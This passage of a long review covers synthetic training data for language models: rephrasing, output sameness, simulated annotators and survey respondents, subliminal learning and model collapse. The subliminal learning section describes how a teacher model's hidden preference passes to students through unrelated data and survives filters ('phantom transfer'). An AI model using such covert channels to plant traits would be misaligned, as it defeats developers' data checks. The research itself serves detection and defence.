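Simple rephrasing did about as well as Cosmopedia. The two best datasets were both built from pages selected for quality, so the table reflects selection as well as rephrasing, though DatologyAI found in separate tests that good source pages alone were not enough to produce the best synthetic text. Cosmopedia was also at a disadvantage because it has only about 27 billion tokens, which had to be repeated about 15 times to make up 40% of a trillion training tokens.

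Other experiments by DatologyAI suggest why synthetic text helps. Training on summaries of web pages worked as well as training on Cosmopedia, so the benefit of prompted text may come largely from packing more information into each token. Model-written continuations of existing pages were little better than repeats of those pages. Text that filled gaps in the web data helped more. For example, only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use language models by chatting with them. Adding conversations improved results, but the benefit soon levelled off.

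When real text is very scarce, developers can rephrase each page many times. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters, starting from 164,000 web documents, or about 200 million tokens. The best model trained on the real documents alone had a loss of 3.55 on new web text. The researchers then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite every document up to 32 times as a Wikipedia article, and mixing these versions with the real documents reduced the loss to 3.41. This raises the typical probability of the correct next token from about 2.9% to 3.3%. They estimate that a model trained only on real text would need 1.48 times as much of it to reach the same loss.

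Joining the 32 versions to the original to make one long "megadocument", instead of shuffling them among other documents, raised the estimate to 1.64. A second kind of megadocument, which split the original into pieces and inserted generated reasoning that led from each piece to the next, raised it to 1.80. Part of the advantage came from longer training, since megadocuments allowed about five times as many training steps before the model began to overfit. With the settings that suited ordinary rephrasing, they gave only a small, constant improvement.

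The generator, Llama, is an outside source here because it had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so the student might simply be absorbing some of its knowledge. Kim and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gains, because they were larger for a student model five times the size, which had less to learn from Llama. They also cite an experiment in which Llama improved its recall of facts by training on its own rephrased text. Ruling out this explanation would require training the generator on the same documents as the student.

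### What developers disclose

Makers of leading models confirm that they use synthetic text but publish little about it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". The description gives neither the proportions nor the names of the models that generated the synthetic data.

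European law goes somewhat further, requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data that includes synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones in *Enforcement day is here!* Some of the published summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. Open Future had earlier complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether these companies use anything close to the 30% share of synthetic data that worked best for Kang and colleagues.

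### Sameness across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that developers get little variety in synthetic text by sampling many answers from one model or by combining the output of several. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then converted the answers into embeddings and measured the similarity between pairs, where identical answers score 1.

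The average similarity between a single model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources, or that models may have trained on one another's output, but they tested neither explanation.

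*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Their pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some effect remained. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be, so it is unclear whether the models are less varied than human writers.

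Counting ideas directly avoids some of these problems. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. The other metaphors varied and included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, but many came from five models that often answered with a list of options. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

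Asking several models the same question is therefore a weak way to get variety in training data, and changing the question works better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts designed to encourage different answers reliably increased variety, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' emphasis on changing how models are trained. Rephrasing also changes the question each time, because every request contains a different page.

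### Dialects and smaller languages

Rephrasing may still remove variety in the language itself. Kang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used prompts for English in the style of Wikipedia. A page written in a regional dialect would probably become standard English, keeping its facts but losing the dialect's grammar and vocabulary. Neither study measured this effect, and it would barely change a loss averaged over mostly standard text.

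The closest evidence concerns single words. Kang and colleagues found that models had particular trouble predicting words that were common in the test text but rare in their training data, such as the Danish "hvor" and the Turkish "dön". Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, although no training set, real or synthetic, covered all the test words. A developer who wants a model to understand a dialect or a small language would therefore do well to keep original text in that language in the training data and test the model on other original text.

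### Imitated annotators

Besides text, developers sometimes want judgements from particular groups of people. To train a filter for offensive comments, for instance, they pay people to rate examples, and ratings can differ by the rater's age, race or gender. If few older people took part, a developer might ask a language model to rate comments as an older person would.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues tested this on five sets of human ratings in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). They gave four language models a description of a person and asked for the rating that person would choose. The table shows the average distance between the models' ratings and the real ones. Ratings ran from 1 to 3 for the safety of chatbot conversations and from 1 to 5 for the other tasks.

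| Task | Random ratings | Same average rating for everyone | LLaMA-3.3-70B | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.954 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 1.068 to 1.449 |
| Politeness | 1.127 | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.956 to 1.350 |
| Safety | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.488 | 0.553 to 1.113 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 1.233 | 0.873 | 1.015 | 0.989 to 1.071 |
| Toxicity | 1.311 | 1.045 | 0.927 | 1.178 to 1.373 |

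LLaMA was the best model overall, but on two of the five tasks it did worse than predicting the same average rating for every person and text. That baseline has an advantage because calculating the average requires real ratings, but a developer filling gaps in a set of real ratings would have them.

Xu and colleagues generally did not find larger errors for minority groups. Exceptions included people of "other" race who rated doctors and people without a high school diploma who rated politeness. Adding synthetic ratings to the real ones improved predictions of individual ratings for offensiveness and safety, where people disagreed a lot, but not for doctors' communication, where judgements depend heavily on a person's own experience of health care. Ratings from randomly chosen imaginary people worked better than ratings from a carefully selected set, so the benefit may have come from having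 more ratings rather than better coverage of groups.

### Imitated survey respondents

Researchers also use language models to imitate people answering opinion surveys. For this to work, the model's answers must reflect how groups differ, and several studies from 2026 suggest that they often don't. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic description changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. This small effect did not reliably bring the answers closer to the group's real views, and racial descriptions were the least reliable.

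Other models' answers do vary with the descriptions, but sometimes in the wrong direction. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compared eleven models with real respondents. The models reproduced differences in circumstances fairly well, since these follow closely from income, age and education. They understated differences in attitudes and reversed some of them. Six models predicted that people of Mexican origin would be less likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but among real respondents they were more likely to. A statistical model trained on respondents' own answers reversed none of the differences, so the error probably came from associations in the language models' training text.

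The size of the error also depends on the group. For a question about vaccine safety, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that all three models tested were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, and two were less accurate for Republicans than for any other group. Six demographic traits explained 28% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors but only 7% of GPT-5.4-mini's. The two models erred in opposite directions, so correcting one model's bias would not correct the other's. The evidence on age is mixed. One study of American respondents found that models imitated older people better, while another found that people over 65 were among those whose opinions models reflected least well.

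Models also use the answer scale differently from people. On one question, they put between 56% and 86% of respondents in the middle category, which 38% of real respondents had chosen. In another comparison, 16% of people answered "not sure" when given the option, compared with 4% of their synthetic counterparts. A synthetic survey could therefore get the average right but underestimate how many people have strong opinions or no opinion.

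More recent models have the same problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and five other models on eight issues and found the same failure across models and populations. The researchers had created equal numbers of imaginary people in each demographic category. Reweighting them to match the real survey's mix of sex, age, education and region barely changed the results, because the answers within each group were wrong.

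The later training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may be part of the cause. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are better suited to imitating respondents. It still advises checking any synthetic survey against real population data before basing decisions on it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The errors in synthetic surveys are at least visible to anyone who compares the answers with real ones. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a way for one model to influence another through data that appear to have nothing to do with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

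1. Give a model, the "teacher", standing instructions such as "You love owls."
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining numbers without the instructions about owls.

When researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when teacher and student had different base models. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a training step on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights closer to the teacher, whatever the output is about.

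Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to the models' internal activations, the values they compute while processing text. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a consistent direction, and this slightly changes the random numbers it writes. A student that learns to produce the same numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the preference usually doesn't pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that the signal is also concentrated in the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions, and that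 ignoring these tokens mostly prevents the transfer.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Most of the experiments fine-tuned the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 1 has only 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 0.9% with different ones.

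*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this account. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, and when Feng and colleagues adjusted the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Limiting how far the weights could change in other ways also strengthened the effect, as did adding more lists. Feng and colleagues think that these limits force the student to reproduce the numbers in a simple way, and that adopting the teacher's preference is one such way. Since LoRA and large datasets are both common, the effect may matter more in practice than Nief and colleagues suggest.

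A shared base model makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and measured how much more likely those students were to name it.

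| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Skills can also pass from one model to another through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary requests, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a second version of the experiment. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

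Most of the developers Kapania and colleagues interviewed checked the data by reading it, which would not reveal a preference hidden in random numbers. Choosing a generator from a different model family should remove most of the effect with numbers, but may not be enough with ordinary text. In experiments that Feng and colleagues call "phantom transfer", a teacher with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to mention or favour the country. The preference still passed to students from other model families. Later work found that the remaining answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading closely.

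## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models

A model trained just once on another model's output can pick up that model's preference for owls. In a long chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, errors can also build up and cause model collapse. Collapse usually begins with the loss of rare cases. In the worst cases seen in experiments, the final model produces nearly the same output every time.

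Model quality declines most when synthetic data completely replace the real data. Keeping the original data, or adding fresh real data in each round of training, prevents most of the damage, but rare cases can still disappear.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

In the simplest example, the generator is a normal distribution, or bell curve. A developer measures the heights of *n* people, calculates their mean and variance, and draws *n* synthetic heights from the curve with that mean and variance. The developer then fits a new curve to the synthetic heights, draws *n* more from it, and so on.

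The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, slightly underestimates the variance. It measures spread around the sample's own mean, which fits the sample better than the true mean does. After *t* rounds, the expected variance is

E[*σ*²_t] = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × *σ*²_0,

where *σ*²_0 is the original variance. With 100 people, each round removes 1% on average. After 100 rounds, 0.99^100 of the variance is left, or about 37%. With 10,000 people, about 99% would be left.

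A common correction to the variance estimate divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. With 100 samples and the correction, the median chain loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average up. Without the correction, the median chain keeps about 13%.

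*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study a single chain of models instead of averaging over many, because the developer of a large language model can afford to run only one.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Shrinking variance affects the extremes most. In the original population, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation taller than the mean, and about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations taller. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about 5% of people exceed the first height and about one in 3 million exceeds the second.

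The same thing happens with categories. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 real records. Suppose a generator learns the exact proportions in those records and draws 1,000 new records at random, the next generator does the same with the new records, and so on. The condition can disappear in any round and cannot return, so the chance that it is missing rises to about 84% by the tenth dataset, counting the real records as the first. A condition that affects one person in 100 is almost certain to appear in the real records but has about an 18% chance of being gone by the tenth dataset.

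Shumailov and colleagues show that if such a chain runs long enough, only one category remains. Each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so a condition that affects 1% of patients has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing from the data.

Real generators make other errors too. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution of heights with two peaks, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Developers' choice of settings can also speed up the loss of rare data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that a low "temperature", which makes a language model favour likely words, removes rare ones from the next model's training data.

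### A chain of small language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on a set of Wikipedia articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34.

They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on this dataset and generated another. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

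Later models trained without any of the original articles got worse at predicting real text. The paper describes the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either an increase of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. When each round of training kept a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Such repetition was common, but when the researchers tried penalising repeated phrases, perplexity doubled. Over the generations, the models produced more of the text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. Later models also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, so training on earlier output added errors as well as reducing variety.

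### Replacing data and accumulating data

In early studies of model collapse, researchers mostly discarded the old data after each round of training. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) thought it more realistic for synthetic data to accumulate alongside real data, as happens on the internet. They compared discarding the old data with keeping it, using language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained on the TinyStories collection. Each model generated a new set of stories as large as the original collection.

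The loss on test stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Because adding stories also gives later models more data, the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the accumulated set. The loss still rose, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when it is itself synthetic.

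Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds for a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for a generator of celebrity faces, where the error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include less common ones such as glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs were still in the training data.

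Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the benefit of accumulation with a chain of linear regressions. Each model predicts a number from *d* features, using *n* training examples per round whose labels contain random noise with variance *σ*². If *c* = *σ*²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1), the expected error after *t* rounds is

- with replacement: *c* × *t*
- with accumulation: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²), which never exceeds *c* × π²/6, or about 1.64*c*.

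Under replacement, every round adds the full effect of its new noise to the existing error. Under accumulation, round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the training data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. With 10 features, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the error after 100 rounds is 10 with replacement and about 0.16 with accumulation.

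The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that every round adds the same number of examples with the same amount of noise. It also assumes that every round reuses the original inputs and that only the labels are new. Rare inputs therefore cannot disappear, so the theorem doesn't show whether accumulating data would protect them.

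A bounded error can still be worse than the error without synthetic data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) found the same factor of π²/6 (about 1.64) when estimating an average from accumulating data. The synthetic examples in this setting contain no new information, and giving them equal weight increases the expected squared error by up to 64% compared with using only the first, real dataset.

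### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by studying a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. They assume that the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. If a share *p* of the data is synthetic, the fitted model ends up between the two rules. As the dataset grows, the extra error approaches

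*p*² × *D*,

where *D* measures the difference between the rules. More data in the same proportions cannot remove this error. Dohmatob and colleagues call this "strong model collapse" and say that it can happen when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%, but the formula has no threshold, and any fixed share of synthetic data leaves some extra error.

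But that error may be very small. At a share of 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of *D*, so a developer would notice it only after reducing every other source of error to a similar level. At 30%, it is 9% of *D*. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so a biased collection of real photographs would cause the same problem.

They found that larger models can suffer more from the mismatch, although the theory predicts that this may reverse once a model is very large compared with its dataset. Their result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that using about 30% rephrased text can speed up training, because synthetic text may bring benefits that the regression leaves out, such as removing clutter from web pages, and because the limit matters only when other errors are small.

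### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of this disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Other definitions refer to the loss of variance or of rare cases, outputs that real data would never contain, or a change in how much a model gains from more data.

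Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph of a face generator's error, which doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the levelling off showed that accumulation avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect developers to avoid a catastrophic rise in average error, because real data remain available and datasets are getting larger and better. They expect some rare cases to be lost, and say the harm often falls on particular groups of people. They also calculate that in a simple chain like the one with patient records, the number of rounds before only one category survives grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before only one category was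 left.

That calculation is reassuring only about the final stage. If someone replaces a dataset with an equally large random sample of it, in which items can repeat, a fact that appeared once has about a 37% chance of being left out, however large the dataset is.

### Fresh real data in every round

In the regression chain, all the real data arrive at the start, but developers can also collect new real data for each round. When Amin and colleagues estimate an average this way, the error falls over time even if nobody can tell which examples are synthetic. If at most half of each round's data is synthetic, the error after *t* rounds is proportional to 1/*t*, as it would be with real data alone. If three-quarters is synthetic, the error is proportional to 1/√*t*. Ignoring constant factors, the error after 100 rounds is about a hundredth of its starting value in the first case and a tenth in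 the second.

In classification, when earlier models supply more than half of the new labels, repeatedly choosing the classifier that best fits all the data can leave an error that never goes away. This can happen even when the task is only to find the right cut-off on a single scale. Amin and colleagues also describe algorithms that find the correct answer whatever share of the new labels comes from earlier models, but their proof ignores how much computation the algorithms need.

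For diffusion models, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculated how quickly fresh data dilute old errors. If a share *α* of each round's training data is fresh, an error made *m* rounds ago counts for only

(1 − *α*)^(2*m*)

of its original size. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten rounds ago still has about 12% of its original effect. With 50%, it has about a millionth. If every round introduces an equally large error, the total settles at about 5.3 times one round's error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. These totals are approximate because the theory leaves out constant factors, and it applies only when each round's error is small.

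The researchers ran 20 rounds on artificial data made up of several clusters. With 10% fresh data, the clusters gradually dispersed. With 50%, they spread but kept their structure, and with 90% they stayed stable.

The same team's *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* identifies a cause of collapse that would remain even if every model learned perfectly. Diffusion models usually stop removing noise slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. This leaves a little noise in each output, which the next model learns as part of the data. When 10% of each round's training data is fresh, successive models approach a mixture in which about 35% of the examples have been blurred more than ten times. Fine structure fades much more than broad shapes. In theory, stopping a little later each round prevents the blur from building up.

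### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

A share of fresh data that protects the average may still be too low for a particular rare group. Developers could check by training many long chains of models, each on the output of the one before, but that would take a great deal of computation. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, November 2026) presents a method that requires less.

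The researchers first run many single rounds of training, each on a dataset with a different number of rare examples, and measure how often the trained model generates rare examples. They then use probability theory to calculate the chance of each possible number of rare examples in the next dataset. Combining the two lets them estimate the risk of failure after six rounds without running a chain for every setting. They count a chain as failed if the most typical rare examples have fallen below half their original share.

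In tests on ten generators of simple two-dimensional data, the predicted risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of them. For the tenth, it was off by 16.4 points, but a separate check had detected that this generator's behaviour was changing from round to round.

The researchers also trained chains of models on small pictures of clothing in which bags were the rare group, and randomly altered some of the synthetic pictures before each round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, so a developer who only counted bags would have missed that the most typical ones had fallen to 57% of their original share. The random changes had made realistic bags less typical, and had altered pictures of other items enough that the classifier labelled them as bags.

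The method predicts what will happen to a group someone has already chosen to track, so it won't reveal a loss nobody thought to look for. The training sets in the main experiments also contained only 128 examples, far fewer than developers normally use.

### Medical notes, X-rays and reports

In medicine, rare cases are often the most important. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 800,000 synthetic data points, including clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-ray images. In the main training loop, each generation trained only on the previous generation's output. They started each generation from the same pretrained model, so any decline came from the data and not from prolonged training.

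One experiment began with 790 clinical notes, of which 632 were for training.

| Text | Unique medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17.5 |
| Generation 1 | 464 | 80.7 |
| Generation 2 | 379 | 213.6 |
| Generation 3 | 303 | 440.5 |
| Generation 4 | 222 | 786.6 |

Two-thirds of the medical terms disappeared over four rounds of training. In a separate experiment on X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures were absent from the fourth generation's sample, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

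Real images did not prevent the decline when the text was synthetic. He and colleagues trained successive generations of a model to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays, with each generation learning from the previous one's reports. The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The share that gave a false all-clear when the X-ray showed a critical problem rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The paper's figures for collapsed lungs are inconsistent. In one passage, the detection rate falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the model finds collapsed lungs in 95% of all images.

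Two doctors also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit to use. They changed 57% of the text from the model generation trained on real summaries and 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations.

The researchers then tried keeping some real data in every round. They used 5,000 reports per round for the text experiment and measured the results after four generations. The last column shows how far patient ages in the generated X-rays had moved from the real distribution.

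| Real data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Shift in patients' ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

The first model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4, so 25% real data prevented nearly all of the increase. But it did not improve the age distribution, and the generated reports used only 43 different words. He et al. suggest that 50% to 75% real data may be necessary. The argument for such a high share is mainly about variety, since the perplexities at 25%, 50% and 75% are close together and the results at 25% varied widely.

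Using more synthetic data did not help. Perplexity rose to 346.6 when the researchers increased the number of synthetic reports to 25,000 by the fourth round and included no real ones.

### Bias that grows from round to round

The generated X-rays also became less representative of women. Men made up 53% of the patients in the real images and about 70% in the fourth generation. When half the training data was real, the share of men stayed at 52.6%, though the results did not improve steadily as the share of real data rose.

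Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot warned in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that repeated training on synthetic data can amplify bias. This is hard to notice early on because a model's overall performance may seem to improve while it gets worse for minorities. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority group, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92% for them but falls from 80% to 70% for everyone else. Average accuracy still rises from 89% to 89.8%, even though the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 22 percentage points.

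*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found this pattern in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic versions of a collection of biographies. Differences between demographic groups grew even while perplexity improved, so a developer who tracked only average loss would have missed the change. The differences grew most when models trained on their own output.

### Filtering and verification

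One remedy is to remove synthetic data before training. Xie and Hu describe watermarks, patterns that a generator hides in its output so that software can recognise it later. Watermarks help only if the generator's maker added them and later editing has not destroyed them. Removing everything synthetic also gives up the benefits of good synthetic data.

Another option is to filter the synthetic data and keep the best examples. For reports, He and colleagues used a separate language model to measure how close each synthetic report was to real ones, then kept the closest 75%. They also favoured unusual reports when choosing which real data to keep. With 25% real data, filtering increased the number of different words from 43 to 93 but barely changed perplexity. For X-ray images, filtering improved quality by 40%, to nearly the level reached with 50% real data and no filtering.

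A filter that accepts typical examples more often than unusual ones can worsen the loss of rare cases. Suppose 1% of correct outputs are unusual, and a filter accepts 95% of the ordinary ones but only half of the unusual ones. If each new model reproduces the proportions it trained on, the unusual share falls to about 0.5% after one round and 0.04% after five. He and colleagues prefer unusual real reports, which works against this effect. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which filtering tended to remove rare groups in this way.

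Verification, such as running generated programs through a test suite, checks whether an output is correct rather than whether it looks typical. Even an imperfect checker can help. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted answers are right, so the next model trains on more accurate data than the last one produced.

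But a checker can only select from the records a model generates, so it can't restore a rare disease that no longer appears in them.

### How close the experiments are to practice

Developers train leading models under different conditions from those in the most alarming experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the internet doesn't disappear after each round of training, and leading laboratories already have large collections of text from before language models were common. Datasets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. By comparison, one of He and colleagues' chains began with 632 notes, and small samples lose rare cases much faster.

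The loops also leave out most of the work developers do on synthetic data. When developers rephrase text, for instance, they start from a new real page each time. They can also select their sources, change their prompts and use generators trained on different data. Training each model on unfiltered output from the last one can show what might go wrong, but not how quickly a commercial model would decline.

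The accumulation experiments are closer to practice but still simplified. A developer with a limited computing budget may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. If each round adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, and nobody collects more real data, only a tenth of the tenth dataset is real. A random sample the size of the first dataset would then contain about a tenth as many real examples of a rare disease. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the average loss seems to stabilise under this arrangement, but they knew of no theory that explained this and no work connecting the way data accumulate to the disappearance of rare cases.

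Synthetic data could come closer to replacing real data in hospitals than it does in web development. He et al. cite a survey in which 31.5% of nonfederal US hospitals were using generative AI in 2024. If software drafts most new notes and doctors approve them without careful reading, a hospital's recent records could become largely synthetic. Doctors add real information when they correct the drafts, but the study's main loop did not include such corrections.

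Old records can't fully replace new observations either, because treatments and diseases change. Even a complete set of a hospital's notes from before 2020 would contain no descriptions of COVID-19.

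## How to combine real and synthetic data in training

Synthetic data help most when real examples are few and the generator is accurate. Training on synthetic data first and real data last has usually worked better than mixing the two, but it often improves only slightly on training with real data alone, and sometimes not at all.

### When a biased source helps

The trade-off is easiest to see when estimating an average. Suppose a developer measures something in *n* real cases with a standard deviation of *s*. The average of these cases has no bias, but chance gives it an expected squared error of *s*²/*n*. A simulator can produce as many independent cases as the developer wants, so their average has almost no random error, but it is always off by *b*. If the synthetic average gets weight *w* and the real one gets 1 − *w*, the expected squared error is

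(1 − *w*)² × *s*²/*n* + *w*² × *b*².

Raising *w* reduces the random error but lets in more of the simulator's bias. The total is smallest when

*w* = (*s*²/*n*) / (*s*²/*n* + *b*²).

If *s* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, then with 100 real cases *s*²/*n* and *b*² are both 0.01, so the best weight on the synthetic data is 50%, which halves the squared error from 0.01 to 0.005. With 10,000 real cases, *s*²/*n* is 0.0001, so the best weight is about 1% and reduces the error by about 1%. Any weight less than twice the best one reduces the error. With 100 real cases, that includes any weight below 100%, but with 10,000, a weight above about 2% increases the error.

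In practice the developer doesn't know *b* and has to estimate it, most obviously by comparing the synthetic average with the real one. But with 100 real cases, the real average has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the bias itself. The bias is therefore hardest to measure when real data are scarce, which is also when synthetic data would be most useful. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, point out that Stein's paradox offers a partial solution. A developer who estimates three or more averages at once can choose the weight from the data and still expect a lower total error than with real data alone, however biased the synthetic data are, but this isn't guaranteed for a single average.

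The formula also fails if the developer fitted the generator to the same real cases. If those 100 cases happen to average 0.1 too high, the synthetic cases will too, and no weighting of the two can correct the error. Comparing the averages would show no bias, so the formula would wrongly put all the weight on the synthetic data.

### Pooling and weighting

The simplest way to combine real and synthetic data is to pool them and weight every example equally. The total weight of the synthetic data then depends only on how many synthetic examples there are. In the example with 100 real cases, adding 100 synthetic ones (also with a standard deviation of 1) lowers the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0075, the lowest that pooling can achieve. Adding 10,000 instead gives an error of 0.0099. Keeping all 10,000 but giving them a total weight of one half would lower the error to about 0.005.

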